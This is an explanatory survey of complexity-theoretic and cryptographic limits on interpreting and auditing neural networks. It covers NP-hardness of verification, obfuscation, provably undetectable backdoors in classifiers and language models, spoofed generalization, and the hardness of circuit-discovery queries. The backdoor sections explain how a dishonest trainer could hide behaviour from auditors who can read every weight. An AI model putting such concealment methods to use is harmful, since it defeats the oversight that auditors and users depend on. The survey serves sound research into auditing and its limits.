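# Computational hardness limits on interpretability and auditing of neural networks

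## Reading a network's internals, and what a hardness result says about it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Theorists have shown that, if some widely held mathematical assumptions are true, no efficient method can answer certain questions about networks in every case. Cryptographers have shown how to obfuscate a program, including a network, so that reading it reveals little about its behaviour. Complexity theorists have shown that common questions about networks are intractable even when nobody has obfuscated them. Regulators and customers want outsiders to examine AI models before anyone relies on them, but these results mean that an examiner who can see every number in a model may still be unable to work out what the numbers do.

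### What is inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through a simple activation function. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The activations, which are the values the neurons output, change with the input. Anyone who has the weights and biases can compute every activation for any input.

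What the numbers mean is another matter. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks of identical shape, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. One has only the weights 1, −1 and 0, and a line of algebra shows that it outputs the larger of its inputs:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and its purpose is much less clear. Given 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049; given 4 and 9, 9.026; given 4 and 93, 92.79. Someone who had only those three runs would guess that this network also computes a maximum, at least approximately. The weights show that it doesn't, because all three weights into the output neuron are positive, its bias is 0.07, and a ReLU never goes below zero, so the output can never fall below 0.07. For the inputs −1 and −2, the output is about 1.07, while the maximum is −1.

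That network has nine weights, but large language models have billions, so interpretability researchers need a more systematic method than inspecting the signs of the weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the weights as implementing a learned algorithm, with different parts carrying out different steps. To reverse engineer it, a researcher splits the network into components, forms a hypothesis about what each one does, and tests the hypothesis. Splitting the network is itself difficult because single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature. The algorithm also doesn't have to resemble one that a person would choose. For example, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, which researchers understood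 only in retrospect.

Researchers often hope to extract a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers understand a network's mechanisms when they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Complexity theory is relevant to this demanding standard because it includes prediction on arbitrary inputs.

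### Audits and access

In an audit, someone who did not build a model examines it to establish whether it has some property. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as combining evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, with verification, which confirms whether a specific claim about it is true. Ordinary testing, where a developer runs the model on prepared inputs and scores the answers, is evaluation. An auditor may run the same tests, but may also have to settle a claim such as "no input makes this model sabotage the code it writes", which covers inputs nobody has tried. The auditor also has to allow for the developer's interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

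How much an auditor can find out about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to choose inputs, run the model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how the output shifts when a number inside the model is nudged) and permission to train the model further. Grey-box access falls in between. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code and documentation.

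Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are a poor way to find rare failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor has to guess which ones are relevant. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit and rightly notes that it lets the auditor observe how the system really behaves. That holds only for the inputs the auditor tried, as the sloppy maximum shows. An interpretation of the weights can cover more inputs, but it may be wrong. Hardness results matter most for white-box audits, since they concern an auditor who has full access and lacks only computing time.

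### Existence, finding and checking

People who disagree about whether networks are interpretable are often answering different questions: whether an explanation exists, whether anyone can find it in reasonable time, and whether anyone else can check a proposed explanation.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study circuits that suffice on their own to reproduce a network's output. They observe that the entire network is always such a circuit, so every network has an explanation of this kind, but the whole network is useless as an explanation. A useful explanation must be short, and a short one may not exist. For example, there may be no circuit of 50 neurons that reproduces the output.

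Even if a network of 1,000 neurons contains a suitable circuit of 50 neurons, it has roughly 10⁸⁵ subsets of that size, so trying them all is infeasible. Finding the circuit therefore depends on whether a faster search exists. The difficulty of checking a proposed circuit depends on the claim made about it. A local claim, that the circuit matches the network on one given input, can be checked by running both on that input. A global claim covers every possible input, so a few runs can refute it but cannot confirm it.

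The gap between a solution existing and being able to find it shows up in practice. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing or compressing the weights of other networks. Some tasks required an impossible edit. The best models could read small networks but could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Similarly, an auditor whose search finds nothing cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the search was too weak.

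### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the cost of solving them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that size, such as n² or n³. A small logic formula gives an example of each class that matters here:

(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃)

Each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each bracket is a clause. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true.

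- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. Whether one given choice of values satisfies the formula is such a problem: substitute the values and look.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that one can check efficiently. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, where the proof is a choice of values that works.
- coNP is the mirror image, in which the "no" answers have short proofs. "Is this formula false whatever the values?" belongs here. One satisfying choice refutes it, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm it for every unsatisfiable formula.
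- Sigma-2 (written Σ₂ᵖ) contains problems of the form "is there a choice of these values such that, for every choice of the others, the formula holds?" Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, describe it as what NP becomes with free access to an oracle that solves NP problems. A request for a short explanation that holds whatever the rest of the input may be has this shape.
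- #P ("sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many choices of values satisfy a formula. Here the answer is three out of eight.

Most researchers believe that NP is strictly larger than P, and Σ₂ᵖ strictly larger than NP. Nobody has proved either.

Theorists compare two problems using a reduction, an efficient procedure that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast solver for B then gives a fast solver for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Because SAT is NP-hard, we can show that a question about networks is also NP-hard by reducing SAT to it, which means translating formulas into networks.

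### A formula written as a network

The translation needs three rules, all valid when the inputs are 0 or 1. The rule for OR is in Bollig's notes, and Barceló and colleagues give the other two.

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- An OR becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the terms in the clause. If every term is 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause comes out as 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause comes out as 1.
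- An AND of m clauses becomes ReLU(sum of the clauses − (m − 1)), which is 1 when all m clauses are 1 and otherwise 0.

Applied to the formula above and tidied up, the rules give a network with three hidden neurons, one for each clause:

| Hidden neuron | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | Bias | Active when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | all three inputs are 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 |
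| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | x₂ and x₃ are both 1 |

The output neuron computes ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃). Each hidden neuron activates when its clause fails, and one active neuron is enough to bring the output down to 0.

For the input (1, 0, 0), h₁ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, h₂ = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and h₃ = ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the output is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. This matches the formula, whose second clause is false. For the input (0, 1, 0), h₁ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, h₂ = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and h₃ = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so the output is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. This also matches the formula, since all three clauses are true.

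The same construction works for any formula. A formula with m clauses becomes a network of m + 1 neurons, which anyone can write down directly, and the network outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. So deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 is the satisfiability problem.

Real networks also accept fractions, which can make the network output 1 even when the clauses can't all be satisfied. For example, four clauses can be made by pairing x₁ or its negation with x₂ or its negation. No choice of true and false satisfies all four, yet their network outputs 1 when both inputs are 0.5. Bollig fixes this by adding neurons that compute ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 for each input x. This expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the question becomes whether some input satisfies every clause and makes all of these expressions zero, which is still NP-hard.

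Simplifying the network does not make the problem much easier. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a hardness result for narrow networks by encoding a whole assignment of truth values in the base-4 digits of one input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Removing the ReLUs does make the problem easier. With purely linear layers, as Bollig notes, it reduces to linear programming, which can be solved efficiently. Each ReLU can be on or off, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations.

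### What follows and what does not

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can correctly decide, for every network, whether any input makes it output 1. This limit applies to all methods, including any that an AI system invents. White-box access does not remove this limit, because the solver in the theorem already has every weight.

Auditors usually need to know whether a network never produces the bad output. Bollig shows that deciding claims of this kind, which cover every input, is coNP-complete. An auditor who finds a bad input can show it to anyone, but if there is none, there may be no short proof of that. For recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length, it is undecidable whether the network accepts any sequence at all, so no algorithm can answer that question in every case.

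NP-hardness does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to read. It means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem, though many instances may be easy. Strictly speaking, it applies only to an infinite family of networks, not to a single one. The network in the table is an instance of an NP-hard problem, yet eight runs are enough to learn everything about it. Large instances can be easy too. For example, if every clause of a formula contains at least one variable without a NOT, setting all the variables to 1 satisfies it, even if the formula has a million variables.

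Average-case hardness is a stronger property, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs it because a cipher is insecure if only a few of its keys are hard to guess. For interpretability, the relevant distribution would be the networks that training produces. The reduction from SAT doesn't establish hardness for those networks, because the ones it uses are constructed by hand.

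Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a sensible start while so little is known about the problems, and say experiments so far suggest it gives a lower bound on the difficulty met in practice. This second claim depends on the experiments, because the theorems would be true even if every network ever trained were easy to interpret. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

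Easy instances exist among networks that do something. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. They then gave the weights and the game's rules and source code to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to turn the network back into ordinary code without running it. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But this network was in effect a compiled program, with only about 4% of its weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked.

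Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly inferred from one classifier's weights that its outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. After Ahmed shuffled the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but was wrong about every pair of classes it then interpreted, apparently because it relied on the class order it remembered from a well-known dataset. This is weak evidence about hardness in the technical sense, since Claude had no tools and Ahmed ran most of the tests only once.

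## The case that a network's weights can hide what it does

The reduction from satisfiability leaves open whether an auditor will ever meet a network that is hard to audit. Cryptographers have shown that a developer who wants to hide a behaviour can produce such networks. For some classes of network, an auditor who reads every weight can do little better than guess whether the behaviour is there. These proofs mostly need average-case hardness because they cover the typical output of the developer's procedure. Nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP alone.

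The work began with ordinary software and the question of whether someone can publish a program that anyone can run but nobody can understand.

### Ideal obfuscation and why it is impossible

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its text reveals as little as possible. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which they first presented in 2001, defined an ideal version for Boolean circuits, which are programs made of logic gates. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. It is ideal, or "virtual black-box", if for every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) there is an efficient algorithm S that can only run C on inputs of its choice, and yet

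|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| ≤ α(k)

Here k is the size of C, an output of 1 means "yes" to some question about C, and the superscript means that S may query C. The function α is negligible, meaning that as k grows it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and the inverse of every other polynomial in k.

If developers could obfuscate neural networks in this way, white-box access would help auditors no more than black-box access. If an auditor could efficiently answer a yes-or-no question by reading the weights, another auditor could answer it by running the model.

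Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. Their counterexample uses the fact that anyone with a program's text can give it to another program as input. It involves two secret strings, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes the text of a program, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who has the text of both programs can run D on C and get 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them, because scrambling doesn't change what they compute. Someone who can only query them has to guess a. If a is 128 bits long, a trillion guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷, so to them C looks just like a program that always outputs zeros. But running D on that all-zeros program would give 0, so someone with the text can tell it apart from C.

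The rest of the proof merges C and D into one program. For circuits, this step uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. An efficient obfuscator would provide one-way functions, so the conclusion that no efficient ideal obfuscator exists requires no unproven assumptions.

The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and only has to hide a single bit. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, it also extends to circuits made of a few layers of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some limit, so these circuits are shallow neural networks. Under that assumption, the weights of some networks always reveal more than their behaviour does.

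The counterexample from Barak and colleagues is only mildly encouraging for auditors. They describe it as somewhat contrived, and it doesn't prevent ideal obfuscation of other programs. They also left open the conjecture that, apart from such special families, any property of a circuit's function that is easy to decide by reading the circuit is also easy to decide by querying it.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

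Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their impossibility proof doesn't rule out, called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires that for every efficient algorithm A there is a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

iO hides which of two equivalent programs of the same size the developer started from. For example, swapping x₁ and x₂ in Bollig's network for the larger of two inputs gives a different network of the same size that computes the same function. If a developer wrote either network as a circuit and applied iO, no efficient reader could tell which one it was.

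So iO hides how a program computes its function, but not the function itself. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, uses a credit card number to illustrate what obfuscation can and cannot hide. If the number appears in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, obfuscation should hide it. If the program prints the number when someone enters 0, no obfuscation can hide it, because anyone can enter 0. Behaviour therefore stays hidden only while the auditor doesn't know which inputs to try.

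The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't require the obfuscated program to be hard to read. An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy it by listing all circuits of the same size as the original in a fixed order and picking the first that computes the right function, and that circuit might be easy to read. The definition also doesn't cover two programs that differ on even one input, as a clean model and a backdoored one do.

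Barak and colleagues nevertheless proved that an efficient iO obfuscator hides about as much as any other obfuscator could. Suppose a rival obfuscator hides some secret in a circuit C. If we pad C with useless gates until it is as large as the rival's output, the two circuits have the same size and function, so nobody can efficiently tell them apart after iO is applied to each. Applying iO to the rival's output can't expose the secret, since anyone who had that output could have applied iO themselves. So applying iO to the padded circuit doesn't expose the secret either.

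In 2001 nobody knew whether iO was achievable. Barak dates the first candidate construction to 2013.

### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on other applications, but this is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because those applications almost never contain the details that trigger it.

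Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures and a secret key. The first procedure replaces honest training and returns a model and the key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′, the trigger, which the model classifies the opposite way from x.

To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a distinguisher D, an efficient algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects tampering. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ a model from the dishonest one. The distinguisher's advantage is

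|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

Suppose an audit flags 90% of backdoored models and 30% of honest ones. Its advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.6, and if half of all models have backdoors, it is right 80% of the time. An audit with no advantage flags both kinds equally often and is right half the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient audit, or distinguisher, has only a negligible advantage as the scale of the problem, set by a number called the security parameter, grows. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for distinguishers that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for those given the model's complete description, including every weight.

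The definition covers every efficient audit, including those nobody has invented yet. Combining the results of many tests doesn't help, because the combination is itself an efficient audit. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate as one without a backdoor, or a simple accuracy test would distinguish them.

Undetectable backdoors would also undermine certificates of robustness. A classifier is robust if small changes to an input don't flip its output. Suppose a training procedure always produced robust classifiers, but someone found an undetectable way to backdoor them so that a small change to any input could flip the output. An efficient test that approved the honestly trained classifiers would have to approve the backdoored ones at almost exactly the same rate, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this holds for any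 robust training method.

### Auditors who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem is that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing some triggers doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. For example, catching several doctored applications wouldn't help a bank produce another.

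The theorem goes further than Casper and colleagues' warning about rare failures, because it shows that even an auditor who chooses each query based on the previous answers will fail.

Access to the weights only partly solves the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the model, so an auditor might notice something wrong with its structure. But they proved that even with the model's full description, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ without the key. Many such inputs exist, and any one of them would be a short, easily checked proof of the fault. Without one, the auditor could refuse to approve the model but could not produce a bad output to justify the refusal.

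### Auditors who can read every weight

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. In both, the trainer picks the hidden layer's weights at random and leaves them alone, and training adjusts only the output layer. The first kind uses a cosine as its activation function and classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

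where the g's and b's are random and training sets only the w's. Machine learning researchers call this method random Fourier features. The second kind uses ReLUs.

For the cosine networks, the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and the problems involve estimating or finding its shortest vectors. An efficient method for telling pure noise from noise that contains a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction, even if it worked only on typical instances, would also solve the worst cases of these lattice problems. If the assumption holds, telling the two kinds of noise apart is therefore hard on average, which the reduction from satisfiability doesn't show.

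For the ReLU networks, the theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard on average. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary unusually strongly in some direction that involves only a few coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues trace its hardness to that of the planted clique problem, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

Under these assumptions, the backdoors in both kinds of network are white-box undetectable, even by a distinguisher that has the training data. The theorem rules out detection by any efficient method, including statistical analysis of the weights and interpretability methods.

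Checking the training process can also miss a backdoor. The dishonest trainer in these theorems runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers. An auditor who confirmed the data and every step of the computation could still approve a backdoored network, unless they also established where the random numbers came from.

These networks are a narrow case, however, because their hidden layer stays as random as it began, whereas developers normally train all the layers. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes, the random layer gives the theorem a known distribution of honest weights to compare with. Nobody has such a precise description of the weights that ordinary training produces.

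According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an attacker without the key to the cosine backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work better than the ones the key provides. The tampering therefore gives the dishonest trainer no advantage over other attackers, even though the auditor still can't detect it.

### Wider classes of networks

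*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered using indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) but concluded that its guarantee seemed too weak to make a backdoored network resemble an ordinary one. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets and training data, so the auditor has to tell an obfuscated backdoored network from an obfuscated honest one.

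Their theorem assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions, and yields backdoors that are non-replicable and white-box undetectable. The version for language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The theorem does not apply if an auditor can insist on seeing the network before it is obfuscated. Developers are unlikely to release such networks soon, since Bogdanov and colleagues judge iO-based constructions far from practical.

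Two papers from 2026 extend the white-box work towards networks used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the approach based on sparse PCA to deep image classifiers that are already trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends cryptographic backdoors to modern image classifiers, relying partly on experiments.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and removed the limit on the auditor's computing power. Their result requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training and has fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't greatly magnify or shrink the differences between the values they receive. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightness values.

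The backdoor key in these networks turns any input into a different one that the network treats as almost identical, whereas the backdoor in the loan example uses a small change to flip the output. Someone could use the key to disguise an input that the network ought to reject.

If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, no test can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage much above √(m/n), even with unlimited time. If n is a million and m is a thousand, that is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so a test would flag backdoored networks at most about three percentage points more often than honest ones. This advantage shrinks as the networks grow, but too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve roughly this advantage.

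The bound on detection doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that nobody without the key can find matching pairs of inputs like those the key produces. Honest networks of this class almost always contain such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. The dishonest trainer's network is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one, but the trainer knows a pair. This is a more basic obstacle for interpretability than lack of computing time, because an auditor could understand the network completely, list every such pair, and still be unable to say with confidence whether its trainer had cheated.

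### Models that only seem to have learned

A developer can also conceal that a model is useless. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that releases a model to recommend one of two drugs based on a patient's genes. The model fits the company's study data perfectly, but doctors can't easily tell whether it works for other patients because another study would be too expensive.

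Moitra and colleagues consider a dishonest training procedure whose models always fit the training data. With equal probability, the model is either right on every valid input or right on only half of them, which is no better than chance. The procedure "strongly spoofs" the correct function if no efficient algorithm can identify which kind of model it has produced more than two thirds of the time, even given the training data and the model's complete description.

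Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and unique signature schemes exist. In a signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check the signatures. A unique scheme allows exactly one valid signature for each message. For iO, they point to a construction that works if four cryptographic assumptions hold.

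An auditor therefore cannot always rely on reading a model instead of testing it on new data. Fresh examples with known answers would expose the useless model almost immediately, so the theorem applies only where they are unavailable. Moitra and colleagues assume that anyone can recognise a valid input but that producing new ones is infeasible. Researchers have also looked for formulas that use a network's weights to predict how well it will do on new data. If the assumptions hold, no efficiently computable formula can separate good models from useless ones in every case.

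The second theorem in *Spoofing Generalization* needs no assumptions, not even P ≠ NP. If the auditor's running time is limited to nᶜ, where n is the length of the model's inputs and c is any constant, a developer with a larger, but still polynomial, time limit can produce models that the auditor cannot classify with accuracy above two thirds. This holds for infinitely many values of n, though not necessarily all. One kind of model is now only approximately perfect, and the other only approximately useless.

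This version is weaker because the auditor's time limit is fixed before the model is designed. A model designed to defeat every audit that takes n³ steps might not defeat one that takes n¹⁰. Moitra and colleagues explain that an unconditional theorem has to be weaker in some such way. If P were equal to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, an auditor could efficiently estimate a model's accuracy over all valid inputs. An unconditional proof that strong spoofing is possible would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE are different, which is a long-standing open problem. The weaker theorem is still relevant to real audits, because outside auditors usually have much less computing power than the developer.

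Spoofed models are easier to reject than models with undetectable backdoors. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a strongly spoofed model is an obfuscated program that doesn't look like an ordinarily trained model. An auditor may be unable to tell whether it works but can still see that it is unusual.

### A developer with something to hide

All these theorems concern a model made by someone trying to hide something. They show that this is possible, but not that any released model contains a hidden behaviour, or that a network is unreadable when its developer wasn't trying to hide anything. Moitra and colleagues call the malicious developer an extreme scenario.

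*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes the reliance on an outside adversary as a key limitation of this line of work, and anticipates the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method for training networks). The paper hypothesizes that ordinary safety training could take the adversary's place, but none of the theorems above address whether training could produce such models without an adversary.

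Even if a backdoor is undetectable, it may still be possible to catch a trigger when it arrives, or to disable the backdoor without finding it. The theorems limit an auditor's ability to judge the model itself. Researchers studying a model they trained themselves can reasonably set these results aside. But an outside auditor cannot assume that the developer is honest when the audit is meant to check this, and Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance requires ruling out this kind of deception.

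## The case that explanation questions are intractable even when nothing is hidden

The theorems about backdoors and spoofed models assume a dishonest developer. Complexity theorists make a separate argument that applies even when the developer is honest. They formalize common questions about a model, such as which features settled a decision or which neurons produce a behaviour, and prove that no efficient method can answer them for every network unless P = NP. This argument covers only the worst case.

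### Three questions about a decision

Barceló and colleagues wanted to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They imagine a journal that lets a model accept or reject papers, and an author who asks why the model rejected theirs. The model reads a list of yes-or-no features and gives a yes-or-no answer. The editor could reply to any of three explanation queries, which are precisely stated questions about a model:

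- Minimum change required: could the author reverse the decision by changing at most k features? The editor might reply that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- Minimum sufficient reason: do at most k of the paper's features settle the decision, whatever the values of the others? Perhaps the model rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point.
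- Counting completions: given the values of some features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? The editor might say that the model accepts only one in 20 of the papers that don't cite the journal.

Barceló and colleagues studied these queries on three kinds of model. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that outputs 1 if the sum of its weighted inputs and a bias is at least zero. A multilayer perceptron has hidden layers of ReLU neurons. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on any path to an answer. In the table, a problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

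| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A small perceptron shows why the first two queries are easy without hidden layers. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, −2 and 1, the bias is −2, and the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The total is 5 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 7, so the output is 1. Flipping the four features lowers the total by 5, 3, 2 and 1, regardless of which others are flipped. Flipping the first leaves 2, and flipping the second as well leaves −1, so the smallest change that alters the output is two flips. If the first feature stays at 1, flipping all the others still leaves a total of 1, so that feature alone is a sufficient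 reason for the output.

Hidden layers make this method fail, because the effect of changing one feature then depends on the values of the others. The smallest sufficient reason is especially hard to find, because there are exponentially many sets of features to consider and checking even one of them is coNP-complete.

### Ranking kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues propose using results like these to rank kinds of model. For a given query, one kind is "strictly more c-interpretable" than another (the c stands for complexity) if the query falls in a lower complexity class for the first kind than for the second. The ranking depends on the assumption that the classes really are different.

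On this definition, decision diagrams do better than multilayer perceptrons on every query in the table, which supports the common belief. Perceptrons also do better than multilayer perceptrons on every query except counting, where the two are equal. An efficient algorithm can still approximate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer perceptron. Neither perceptrons nor decision diagrams rank above the other overall, since each does better on one query.

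The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all its hardness results for networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which measures how a problem's difficulty depends on particular quantities as well as on its overall size. They showed that, for the minimum change query, networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36. This result assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse and that the weights have a limited number of digits.

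Such a ranking measures how much computation an algorithm needs, which may have little to do with what a person can understand. An algorithm can quickly find the minimum change for a decision tree with a million nodes, but nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking depends on the choice of queries.

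### Questions about circuits

Interpretability researchers usually want to know which components of a network are responsible for its behavior. Adolfi and colleagues turned this into a set of queries about multilayer perceptrons. They had made an earlier version of their intractability argument to cognitive scientists, many of whom hoped to learn about minds from artificial networks because they can observe and alter every part of a network. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) argued that basic questions about circuits are infeasible to answer even approximately, despite this full access.

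Four kinds of circuit are central to the later work:

- A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output by itself, after one removes all the other neurons.
- A necessary circuit has at least one neuron in common with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all.
- An ablated circuit is a set of neurons whose removal from the full network changes the output.
- A patched circuit carries a behaviour from one input to another. The researcher runs the network on input y and records the activations, then runs it on input x while overwriting the circuit's activations with the recorded ones. The circuit qualifies if the network now gives its output for y.

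Each query is for a circuit of at most k neurons and has a local version, for one or more given inputs, and a global version. Adolfi and colleagues also studied circuit robustness, meaning whether a network's output stays the same when any k neurons in a given set are removed.

| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablated circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
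| Patched circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, at most Σ₂ᵖ |
| Circuit robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

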